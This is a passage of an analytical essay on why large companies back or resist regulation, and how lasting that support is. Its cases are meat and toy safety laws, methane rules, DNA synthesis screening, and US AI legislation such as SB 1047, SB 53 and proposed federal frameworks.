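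A small packer that could not meet the federal standard could stop selling across state lines instead of closing. Until 1967, Congress did not require inspection of meat sold within a state to match the federal standard. Closing was therefore most likely for small packers that depended on customers in other states, however clean their plants were.

### Toys after the lead recalls

In 2007 several dozen companies recalled toys, many of them made in China, because of lead paint and other hazards. Lead can permanently damage a child's brain. Mattel, the largest US toy maker, issued six of the recalls, covering more than 2 million toys, according to Claims Journal (2009). That September the toy industry's trade association asked the federal government to make safety tests compulsory. President George W. Bush signed the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act in August 2008. The law set strict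 limits on lead and required manufacturers to have children's products tested by an independent laboratory before sale.

Mattel lobbied hard for an exception in the law that let a company use its own laboratory if it could show the Consumer Product Safety Commission that employees were protected from pressure to pass a dangerous product. In August 2009 the commission approved seven of Mattel's laboratories, the first to qualify. It later approved four more, two of them Mattel's, for a total of 11, compared with nearly 250 independent laboratories.

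It is unclear how much Mattel spent lobbying for the exception. Reason's *Plastic Politics* reports that it spent $1 million. *CPSC Exempts Mattel From Toy Testing Requirement*, which relies on the Associated Press, says the company spent $1 million on all federal lobbying in 2007, so it probably spent less on the exception.

An outside test cost hundreds to thousands of dollars per product. If it cost $1,000, a company that sold 200,000 of a toy would pay half a cent per toy, while someone who made 200 by hand would pay $5. Mattel had to pay for testing too, but it had run its own laboratories for about 25 years, so it had already paid much of the cost. Michael Green of the Center for Environmental Health, a campaign group, told California Apparel News that the exception gave Mattel a competitive advantage.

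Don Mays of Consumers Union, the publisher of *Consumer Reports*, also objected on safety grounds. He told the San Mateo Daily Journal that letting companies do their own testing was a little like having a fox guard the henhouse. The commission replied, according to The Toy Book, that Mattel had shown its laboratories would protect children at least as well as outside ones. Mattel had not had another lead recall by September 2009, which is mildly reassuring. But two years is a short period, and the company had strong reasons of its own to avoid a repeat of 2007.

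Not all large companies wanted the law. The National Association of Manufacturers, whose members include many of them, warned that thousands of manufacturers and retailers would find it practically impossible to meet the new lead limits. Although the commission postponed enforcement of the testing rules, some small-business owners said they were closing largely because of the law. It is hard to tell how many would have survived without it, since it came during a severe recession.

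Congress amended the law in August 2011. A manufacturer can now register as a "small batch" producer if it takes in no more than $1 million a year from consumer products and makes no more than 7,500 units of the product. It must still meet the safety limits, but it can skip some of the outside tests, except those for the most serious hazards, including lead paint, small parts a child could choke on, and cribs. The commission had ruled in 2009 that some materials, such as untreated wood, do not need a lead test. In CPSC's *Regulatory Flexibility Act Review of Testing and Labeling Regulations*, commenters agreed that the agency's measures had reduced the burden on small businesses, but they asked for more exemptions.

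The amendment is good evidence that the original law had burdened small producers more than safety required. It came three years later, too late to help any that had already closed. It also does little for a company with sales of $2 million, which is over the exemption's limit but still much too small to run its own laboratory.

### Share prices and the cotton-dust rule

Another way to find out who gains from a rule is to look at share prices. If investors expect a rule to raise a company's profits, its shares should rise when the rule becomes more likely. Researchers estimate how much the shares would have moved anyway, given the movement of the whole market, and treat the remainder as the effect of the news:

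abnormal return = actual return − return expected from the market.

If a company's shares usually move with the market but rise 3 percent on the day of an announcement while the market rises 1 percent, the abnormal return is 2 percent.

Maloney and McCormick used this method to test their theory that a costly rule can benefit an industry by reducing its output. One of their cases was the federal limit on cotton dust, which causes lung disease in textile workers. W. Kip Viscusi had described the limit as a possible barrier to entry, and Maloney and McCormick found that investors expected textile companies to gain from it. They found similar gains for companies that smelted copper, lead and zinc after a court decision restricted new sources of pollution in areas with clean air. Such a restriction makes it harder to build a competing smelter.

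Hughes, Magat and Ricks (1986) re-examined the cotton-dust rule in *The Economic Consequences of the OSHA Cotton Dust Standards* and reached a different conclusion. They studied share prices at each major step in the rule's development, up to the Supreme Court's decision to uphold it in 1981. No single event had a significant effect on share prices. Taken together, the events suggested that investors expected the rule to hurt the industry or make no difference to it, and larger cotton companies had no advantage.

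Studies of this kind have difficulty measuring the effects of regulations that are adopted slowly, because investors anticipate them. If investors already thought a rule was 80 percent likely, and it would add 5 percent to a company's value, final approval would raise the shares by only 1 percent, which could easily be lost in ordinary daily movements. Hughes and colleagues reduced this problem by combining several events, so their result deserves more weight than one based on a single announcement. Their result does not affect the finding about smelters. Most small mills had no publicly traded shares, so neither study could directly measure what happened to them.

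### Compliance costs and the size of the firm

Pollution rules offer better evidence on small producers, because the census of manufacturers counts plants of every size. Pashigian compared industries that had to spend heavily on pollution control with industries that did not, over periods ending in 1977. The number of plants usually grows with an industry's output, but it did not in the high-cost industries. Wages also fell more in these industries than in the others as a share of the value produced, which suggests that the rules favored plants that relied on machinery. Pashigian considered regulation the likely cause. However, a small plant that closes may have belonged to a large company rather than a small firm.

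A firm's size may matter less than how easily it can adapt. In Kennard's model of climate policy, rules that raise costs shift market share to the firms that can adapt most cheaply. A small producer of clean electricity could therefore gain from a rule that hurts a much larger coal company. When a large firm supports a strict rule, its small competitors have reason to worry only if they would find it harder to comply than the large firm would.

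The broadest evidence comes from payroll data. In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) worked out how much of each occupation's time goes to complying with government rules and combined this with detailed records of businesses' employees. They estimated that firms spent between 1.34 and 3.33 percent of their wage bill on compliance from 2002 to 2014, depending on the method, and that the total was $239 billion in 2014.

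The share of wages that firms spend on compliance rises and then falls as firms grow, whereas it would fall steadily if compliance were mainly a fixed cost. In the published version of the study, Trebbi and Zhang found that firms with around 500 employees spent a share of wages on compliance that was about 47 percent higher than the smallest firms' share and 18 percent higher than the largest firms'. If the smallest firms spent 1 percent of their wages on compliance, firms with around 500 employees would spend about 1.47 percent and the largest about 1.25 percent.

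One likely reason is that many US rules, such as the 2011 toy amendment, exempt firms below a certain size. A middle-sized firm pays the full fixed cost but spreads it over fewer sales than its largest competitors do. On these figures, a large firm that used such rules to burden its rivals would on average gain an advantage over middle-sized firms, but not over the smallest ones.

This does not show that regulation is harmless to small firms. The study measures only existing businesses, so it misses companies that closed because of a rule or never opened. The figures also average over all regulations, and the effect of a single rule can be quite different. The toy law's main cost was a fee to an outside laboratory, which payroll figures leave out. Trebbi and colleagues argue that such omissions are small, because in industry surveys, outside advisers made up only 2.8 percent of compliance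 costs in finance and 8.7 percent in manufacturing. Those are averages for whole sectors, and a small firm without its own experts probably depends more on outside help.

### Whether the firms that closed were less safe

A compulsory test that firms must pay for can drive out safe products that a government inspection would leave on the market. Suppose two small toy makers each earn $800 a year from one design, and only one of them uses lead paint. If the law requires each to buy a $1,000 test, both will drop their designs, although one of the toys is safe. If a government inspector tests the toys for free, only the maker of the dangerous toy has to stop.

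Under the 1902 act, officials refused licenses to plants after finding faults in them, and gave the owners a chance to correct them. That is reasonable evidence that the law removed some of the worse producers. The evidence is less clear for plants that closed without an inspection. Their owners may have expected to fail one, or decided that their sales did not justify the trouble.

The evidence is weaker for meat and toys. The 1906 law left small packers a way to avoid inspection, and the worst publicly known conditions were in the largest plants. The 2008 law required the same tests of careful and careless toy makers, so those that sold few copies of each design were the most likely to quit. Mattel's recalls involved more than 2 million toys, far more than most small producers could sell.

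This does not mean that small firms should be exempt from every rule. Swallowing lead paint is just as dangerous to a child when the toy came from a small workshop, and the St. Louis laboratory was dangerous partly because it had so little money and staff. The 2011 amendment sensibly kept outside tests for the worst hazards and relaxed others. Public funding of inspections, as in 1906, also spares small producers a cost without lowering the standard. A large firm that wants a rule mainly for safety has little reason to oppose either arrangement, but one that hopes the rule will drive out small competitors has a reason to oppose both.

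## Whether support lasts once a law is in reach: oil companies and makers of synthetic DNA

The best test of a company's support for regulation comes when a government is close to adopting or repealing a rule. ExxonMobil supported a carbon tax for years without facing that test, but its support for methane rules was tested. Several makers of synthetic DNA have endorsed a bill that is now before Congress.

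### ExxonMobil and the carbon tax

A carbon tax charges companies for each ton of carbon dioxide their fuel releases. Rex Tillerson, then ExxonMobil's chief executive, endorsed one in January 2009. Congress was working on cap-and-trade at the time, and ExxonMobil opposed the bill the House passed that June. The timing suggests the company wanted an alternative to a law it disliked. But Tillerson argued that a tax would be simpler and its cost more predictable, and many economists agreed.

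ExxonMobil also had a commercial reason to like the tax, because it sells natural gas, which competes with coal. A coal plant releases about 1 ton of carbon dioxide for each megawatt-hour of electricity, and a gas plant about 0.4 tons. A tax of $40 a ton would therefore add about $40 to the cost of a megawatt-hour from coal but only about $16 to one from gas. The company would have lost some oil sales, though.

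ExxonMobil, BP, Shell and others were founding members of the Climate Leadership Council, which campaigns for a carbon tax. The Council's 2017 plan would have introduced the tax in exchange for repealing many federal limits on carbon dioxide and ending lawsuits against companies over their past emissions. The Council dropped the protection from lawsuits in 2019. The 2017 plan would have appealed to a company that feared damages or stricter rules. In 2018 ExxonMobil pledged $1 million to the campaign, about 0.005 percent of its profit that year.

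In 2021 activists from Greenpeace UK posed as corporate headhunters and secretly recorded Keith McCoy, a senior ExxonMobil lobbyist in Washington. Unearthed, Greenpeace UK's journalism unit, published his remarks that June. McCoy said the company knew that nobody was going to propose a tax on all Americans, but that supporting one "gives us a talking point". HuffPost said the remarks appeared to confirm that the company had backed the tax to head off more popular climate policies.

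The recording is less clear than that. Axios' *Exxon lobbyists' unfiltered climate remarks caught on video by Greenpeace* (2021) reports that McCoy also said ExxonMobil would support a carbon tax if someone put forward a bill. Darren Woods, who had succeeded Tillerson, disavowed McCoy's comments. House Oversight Committee Republicans (2021) asked for the unedited video to judge the context. McCoy also thought he was talking to recruiters, so he had a reason to sound shrewd. But his job was to know what Congress might pass, and his prediction was reasonable.

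He was wrong that nobody would propose the tax. More than 80 House members had sponsored a carbon tax bill introduced in 2019, though it never came to a vote. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, who sponsored similar bills, complained for years that the oil companies didn't help the bills in Congress. ExxonMobil may have objected to the details, but if it wanted the tax, it could have lobbied for a version it liked.

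The Council first stood by ExxonMobil after the recording appeared, Hart Energy reported, but suspended its membership on August 6. ExxonMobil called the decision "counterproductive" and said it would continue to promote carbon pricing, according to Argus Media's *ExxonMobil suspended from climate group*. No bill was about to pass, so the suspension doesn't show whether ExxonMobil would have supported one that was.

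### Why a gas seller may want methane rules

Natural gas is mostly methane, so a company that stops a leak has more gas to sell. Venting, flaring and leaks wasted an estimated $3.5 billion worth of US gas in 2023. But a company can save its own gas without a law, so the savings better explain why it would repair leaks than why it would ask for regulation.

Leaks also threaten the market for gas, which companies promote as a cleaner fuel than coal. Burning a kilogram of methane produces 2.75 kilograms of carbon dioxide. Over 20 years, a kilogram that leaks warms the climate about as much as 80 kilograms of carbon dioxide. If companies leak 3 kilograms for every 100 that customers burn, the leaks add the equivalent of 240 kilograms of carbon dioxide to the 275 from burning. That nearly doubles the effect on the climate and removes most of the advantage over coal.

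S&P Global reported in 2026 that ending the federal rule could make business harder for US gas exporters, who need to show foreign buyers that their methane emissions are under control. Pipelines mix gas from many producers, so a careful company can lose customers because of its competitors' leaks. A federal rule covers those competitors' wells, which the company cannot repair itself.

### What the oil companies did when the rules came under attack

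In August 2020 the first Trump administration repealed the federal limits on methane from new oil and gas sites. The Hill's *Major oil companies oppose EPA methane rollback* named Shell, BP and ExxonMobil among the companies that did not support the change. This is some evidence against the defensive explanation, since the government was removing a rule rather than threatening a new one. But an election was three months away, and the companies may have expected a Democratic president to impose stricter limits.

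The Biden administration completed a much broader rule in December 2023. It required companies to find and repair leaks at well sites and gave them two years to stop routine flaring (burning gas they do not collect for sale), according to the Washington Examiner's *EPA delays methane rule for oil and gas as rollback looms*.

Owners of low-output wells had the most to lose from federal methane rules. If inspections and repairs cost $3,000 a year per well, that would come to 82 cents a barrel for a well that produces 10 barrels a day, but less than 2 cents for one that produces 500. Many smaller producers opposed the rules for this reason.

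These low-output "stripper" wells also cause much of the harm. *EPA to Loosen Methane Rules, Boosting Pollution From Oil and Gas Wells* (Cuadros, 2026) reports that they produce 6 percent of the country's oil and gas but release roughly half of the industry's methane. On those figures, stripper wells release on average about 16 times as much methane per barrel as other wells. A rule designed only to protect the climate would fall heavily on them.

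ExxonMobil and Shell also probably could not profit much from closing such wells. As Salop and Scheffman showed, a company gains from its rivals' higher costs only if the market price rises. The United States produces roughly a fifth of the world's oil, so its stripper wells together supply little more than 1 percent of the world total. Gas prices depend more on US supply, but 6 percent of that supply is still a small share. The large companies had more to gain from a better reputation for gas than from the loss of these competitors.

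They supported the 2023 rule, but not all of its details. In May 2024 the American Petroleum Institute, which represents the largest companies, and another producers' group petitioned the EPA to reconsider parts of it, according to Harvard EELP (2026), an environmental law program. The Biden administration agreed to reconsider the limits on flares and vented gas. In April 2026 the Trump administration loosened those limits by more than the EPA had first proposed, according to Harvard EELP's *EPA Finalizes Weakened Standards for OOOO Rules*.

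The EPA had begun a broader rollback in 2025, when it postponed the deadlines for complying with the rule and proposed to end the program under which companies report their greenhouse gas emissions. The National Security Archive (2026), a research group that publishes government records, describes how ExxonMobil, Shell and the American Petroleum Institute objected to ending the program. Companies had a commercial reason to keep it, because they need credible figures to show foreign buyers that their leaks are small. But reporting a leak is much cheaper than repairing it. Industry groups had also sued over a revised methane reporting rule that took effect in January 2025.

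*With methane rules on the chopping block, where does Big Oil stand?* (2025), from the campaign newsletter ExxonKnews, accuses the large companies of claiming to support methane rules while working to weaken them. The 2024 petition gives this some support, although a trade association does not always ask for what each member wants. The large companies mostly seem to have wanted a federal rule milder than Biden's, and by February 2026 they looked likely to get one. The EPA was withdrawing the finding on which most US climate rules rested, but *The awkward exception in EPA's climate repeal* (Chemnick, 2026) reported that the agency planned to keep the methane rule, with changes the industry had requested.

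In October 2026 the EPA went further. Offshore Engineer's *US Set to Roll Back Methane Leak Controls on Oil and Gas* (2026) reported that the agency would propose scrapping the rule, though AP's *Trump plans to loosen restrictions on methane emissions from oil drilling* (2026) said the plan would loosen it. The draft focuses on wells that produce at most 15 barrels a day, which make up about four-fifths of US wells, according to Industrial Info Resources' *EPA Proposal Seeks to Ease Rule Lowering Methane Emissions*.

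This proposal is a harder test of the large companies' support than the earlier changes were. Looser limits on flares saved them money too, but relief for stripper wells would mainly help other producers and leave the gas industry's worst leaks in place. A company that wants methane rules to protect its reputation or the climate should oppose the proposal, but one that supported the rules only to avoid stricter ones has little reason to object while the government is deregulating. ExxonMobil and Shell have defended emissions reporting, but that does not show how hard either would fight for the limits themselves. BP's position since 2025 is less clear.

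### Why DNA makers screen their orders

Laboratories order custom DNA by sending a company the sequence they want. Most use it for ordinary research, but someone could order parts of a dangerous pathogen. In 2002 scientists built poliovirus from chemicals, and in 2006 *The Guardian* bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a supplier that had not properly checked the order.

*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that makers of synthetic DNA began to use screening software in the mid-2000s. In 2009 several large suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed to follow a common protocol, which makes it harder for a customer refused by one member to buy from another. The US government issued its first guidance, which was voluntary, in 2010.

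To screen an order, a DNA company compares the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins and checks that the customer is a legitimate researcher. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) attributes the early screening efforts to concerns about misuse, reputation and regulation. DNA companies share the reputational risk, as oil companies do with methane. If a terrorist used DNA from a careless supplier, customers and legislators would probably distrust the whole industry.

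Screening software is cheap, and some of it is free. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) reports that the skilled staff who review suspicious or ambiguous orders cost more. Nearly all of the suppliers and scientists interviewed for the paper said the biggest cost came from not knowing how much screening was enough.

Suppose a supplier makes a profit of $10 on a typical order, and one order in 100 needs two hours of review by an expert paid $100 an hour. The reviews cost an average of $2 an order, or a fifth of the profit. A supplier that skips them can charge less, and its customers never have to wait for a review or explain their research. The Staffordshire potteries described the same problem of being undercut in 1863.

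Hovde and colleagues cite an estimate that 20 percent of orders for synthetic DNA still go unscreened. The share of suppliers that do not screen may be much larger. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, found that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify. Both figures can be true because a few large companies, most of which screen, fill most orders.

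### The bills they backed and the state of the law

In January 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which would require suppliers to screen every customer and order, whoever pays for the research. Senator Cotton's office listed Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies (IDT) and Ginkgo Bioworks among the bill's supporters. Twist and IDT are two of the four companies that dominate the bulk market. Emily Leproust, Twist's chief executive, has said that most DNA companies are "good actors" but some are not, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2025* (2026).

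The bill would also require audits and allow penalties of up to $750,000 for companies that broke the rules, according to PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). Another supporter, Aclid, sells screening services and would gain customers directly, much as coal producers gained from the scrubber requirement. Mandatory screening also has "Baptists", who support it on principle. In June 2026 scientists, security experts and former White House officials called for it in an open letter, which GEN published as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

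Congress had not passed the Senate bill or a similar House bill by mid-November 2026. On November 5 the White House issued a policy that will take full effect in October 2027. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, which must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA. Buyers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

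The policy does not cover privately funded buyers. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, about 25 percent of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, two biosecurity specialists at the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative point out that a supplier with only private customers still has little reason to pay for screening. A future president could also change the policy without asking Congress.

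The United Kingdom has had only voluntary screening guidance since October 2024. In February 2026 the minister Patrick Vallance told Parliament that the government was monitoring how many companies followed it. By August ministers were considering a screening law, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a compulsory system for all suppliers, with fines of up to 5 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the European Union to adopt it in 2027.

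### Comparing the cases

The table applies three of the six tests to each campaign.

| Test | ExxonMobil on a carbon tax | Large oil companies on methane | DNA makers on screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did support begin? | In 2009, while Congress was considering cap-and-trade | By 2020, while the EPA was repealing limits | They screened from the mid-2000s and later endorsed a mandate |
| How did they treat stronger bills or rules? | ExxonMobil opposed cap-and-trade | They defended federal involvement, but their trade association sought looser limits | Several endorsed a bill that covers the whole US market, with audits and fines |
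| What did they give up before the law required it? | Very little | The cost of repairing some leaks, partly repaid in gas | The cost of screening, and some sales |

The DNA makers have the best record on all three. They began screening years before the government asked them to and continued through long periods when no law was likely, which counts against the defensive explanation. But a mandate would require less change from them than it might seem, because they already do much of what the bill would require. Their support has also not yet been tested in the last stage of a bill, when legislators settle the details. Mehta and Hopkins note that the industry broadly supports a requirement but that the details matter.

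The same record is also consistent with companies wanting to burden cheaper rivals. Hovde and colleagues, who favor a mandate, argue that it would help US suppliers compete with less secure, lower-cost firms abroad, especially in China. They dismiss the charge of regulatory capture, partly because screening tools are cheap and small firms mostly sell specialized products for which screening is a minor expense. But they also say that large US companies can spread the fixed costs of screening over more orders. That advantage could make a mandate harder for small firms to bear. Mehta and Hopkins take the risk more seriously and recommend public standards and outside screening services so that small suppliers do not have to build their own systems.

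The two explanations are hard to separate because the suppliers that undercut the consortium also create much of the danger. Any effective rule would raise those suppliers' costs, whether its supporters cared about biological weapons or market share.

Which version of the bill the companies support would be better evidence. Suppose one version requires every supplier to buy a private certification for $100,000 a year, a heavy cost for a startup, while another lets suppliers use a free government-approved screening tool that works just as well. A large company concerned only about safety would have no reason to insist on the certification, but one that wanted fewer competitors would prefer it.

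The companies' response to rules that cost them more than they cost their rivals would also help show whether their support lasts. IDT, for example, sells large numbers of short DNA strands, many of them below the 50-nucleotide limit in the new federal policy. If scientists showed that customers could assemble such strands into something dangerous, a responsible company would accept screening of orders for short strands, even though it would bear much of the cost.

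Chinese suppliers could provide another test. BGI, one of the largest, already belongs to the consortium. If BGI and other Chinese suppliers obtained US certification and kept their prices low, a mandate would do much less to protect American companies from them. If American suppliers still lobbied for the mandate, and for enough inspectors to enforce it, it would be harder to accuse them of acting only against their rivals.

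## What AI developers have asked for and what they have opposed

AI developers have asked for regulation since 2023, and most of them have also opposed particular laws. The table lists the main positions of six companies. Nvidia mostly sells the chips that the others use to train their models.

| Company | What it has asked for or endorsed | What it has resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | State transparency laws; compulsory outside tests; government power to block models | The first version of California's SB 1047; a ban on state AI laws |
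| OpenAI | Federal licenses (2023); national rules on testing and incidents (2026); shared limits on superintelligence | "High-risk" status in the EU's AI Act; SB 1047; separate rules in each state |
| Google | A global pact to keep humans in control of AI | SB 1047; separate rules in each state |
| Microsoft | Federal licenses (2023); regulation in general (2026) | Separate rules in each state |
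| Meta | A single, light national standard | SB 1047; the EU's code of practice; review of models before release |
| Nvidia | A single national standard | Limits on chip exports to China; separate rules in each state |

### Licensing and the EU's AI Act

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a US Senate subcommittee for a new federal agency to license AI systems above a certain level of capability. The agency would be able to revoke the license of a company that broke its safety standards. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, endorsed licensing the same month.

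OpenAI was less eager for rules in Europe. The EU's AI Act, then being drafted, places the heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. In 2022, OpenAI told EU officials that its GPT-3 model was not high-risk in itself, although customers could put it to risky uses, according to documents *Time* obtained the following year. The European Parliament's text of June 2023 gave developers of general-purpose models separate duties and did not class the models as high-risk. Altman said in May 2023 that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply, but he took this back within days.

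These positions were compatible, since Altman wanted licenses only for systems more powerful than GPT-3. But in May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous.

### SB 1047

California's legislature considered a much stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. The first version would also have let the state penalize a developer for unsafe practices before any harm occurred.

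OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that it would slow innovation and that Congress should regulate frontier AI instead of the states. Google and Meta objected too. Anthropic offered to support the bill if its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, dropped a planned state agency and made the bill rely more on liability after a disaster. Wiener made many of these changes, and in August Anthropic wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

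Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave his own account in a long post on X in December 2026. *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reproduces the post in translation. Amodei wrote that he had concluded Newsom would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company was neutral, and Anthropic was not yet large. He spent hours a day on the bill for several weeks, drafting alternative versions and writing most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments. Anthropic also tried to persuade other companies to soften their opposition, but those companies found even the amended bill too strict.

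Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. Amodei still thinks the original bill never had a chance and that safety advocates' campaign for it helped create a lasting coalition against regulation. The first claim is plausible, since Newsom rejected even the milder version. The second is much harder to check, because the companies and investors in that coalition had their own reasons to oppose regulation.

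### The first state laws on frontier AI

In 2025 Wiener introduced another bill, SB 53, which relies on disclosure, and Newsom signed it that September. In December New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act after negotiating changes that brought it close to the California law. The table describes the RAISE Act with those changes.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
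| Developers with the fullest duties | Those with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $500 million in annual revenue | The same |
| Safety plan | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
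| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 |

SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. Neither law requires a model to pass a test before release or gives the state power to block its release.

Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 about three weeks before Governor Newsom signed it. OpenAI did not endorse the bill, and asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with the state's rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Trade groups representing large technology companies opposed the bill. OpenAI and Meta spoke well of the law after Newsom signed it.

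According to Amodei's December post, Wiener used a stronger draft by Anthropic as one of his sources for the law, but then had to compromise until at least one other large developer was neutral. Amodei writes that the law allowed Anthropic to push for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts.

Anthropic was slower to support the RAISE Act. In June 2025, co-founder Jack Clark complained that the version before the legislature could expose small companies to multimillion-dollar fines for minor technical violations. Both Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the final law. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei counts the RAISE Act among the laws Anthropic helped pass, along with SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315. In a December post, he calls the Illinois law the strongest in the country.

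### Attempts to block state laws

While states were writing these laws, Republicans in Congress were trying to stop them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without setting federal safety rules in their place.

OpenAI had similarly proposed in March that the federal government shield AI companies from state laws if they voluntarily worked with the government. The *Financial Times* reported in June that lobbyists for Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon were urging the Senate to accept the ten-year ban. Amodei argued against the ban in *The New York Times* and proposed a federal transparency standard. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

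Another attempt, through the annual defense bill, failed later that year. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and state legislatures kept passing new AI laws.

In 2026 members of Congress began to combine preemption of state laws with federal duties for developers. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. In July Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) traces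 this bill to the broader proposal. Lawmakers who want to protect states from preemption therefore have to decide how strong a federal law would need to be to justify overriding state laws.

### Political spending

Leading the Future, a super PAC, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not give money to candidates. Its backers included Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI. OpenAI itself was not an announced donor. The group wants one national policy instead of state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

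In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates of both parties who favor AI safeguards. Amodei says in the December post that Anthropic funded opposition to Leading the Future and put considerable effort into fighting federal preemption. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into its own super PACs, mainly to support industry-friendly state candidates.

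The donations show a company's position more clearly than a general call for regulation does. Brockman's are harder to interpret because he gave as an individual while OpenAI was taking its own positions. He later signed OpenAI's call for limits on superintelligence.

### Anthropic's June framework

In June 2026 Anthropic concluded that transparency laws were no longer enough. It had recently built Claude Mythos Preview, a model that found thousands of serious security flaws in widely used software. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* noted that Anthropic's new proposals went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

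Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* summarizes a plan called the Advanced AI Framework. The framework covers four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, models that escape their developers' control, and the automation of AI research, which could make the other three worse. Developers would have to test their models for these dangers, publish the results and hire at least one qualified outside evaluator to review them. They would also have to protect their models from theft. The government could block a dangerous release or fine the developer in proportion to its worldwide revenue, with larger fines for repeated violations.

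The framework covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53. A common estimate is

training calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and tokens are the words or word fragments the model learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would just pass 10²⁵. Its developer would still be exempt unless it earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

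In his June essay, Amodei compared the plan to the way the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Either a government agency or private evaluators that the government authorizes and inspects could run the tests. He also wanted safeguards against political favoritism, so that officials could not use the power to punish a company they disliked.

Anthropic said that Congress should override state laws only with a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's framework. It said that even under such a law, states should stay free to regulate other matters, such as child safety and consumer protection.

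### "We Must Pace the Frontier" and the White House accord

On September 12 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which went beyond testing and proposed three steps to slow AI development. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, democratic governments would work with the industry to control the pace of AI, and the United States would seek a safety agreement with China while keeping its limits on chip exports. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

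*AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Altman agreed within hours and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI backed the general direction. Altman supported safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, but said that pacing did not mean an end to innovation (Kanchwala, *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*).

President Trump called talk of AI's dangers a "HOAX" that helped China, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). On September 29 he offered the companies a voluntary accord on self-policing instead of a law, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Basu (2026) describes the accord in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing" and refers vaguely to future laws or regulations.

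Anthropic's Amodei told reporters the document was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's adviser, treated the matter as settled. Companies as different as Anthropic and Meta signed it, so a signature is weak evidence of which laws a company would accept.

### The draft bill that leaked in October

Anthropic had meanwhile been showing members of Congress a confidential draft bill, which *Politico* obtained and published on October 16. Anthropic confirmed the draft was genuine and said it put the June framework into legal language, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

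Under the draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine developers and their models. A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent danger would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. SB 53 uses similar figures, but to define which dangers a developer must plan for and report.

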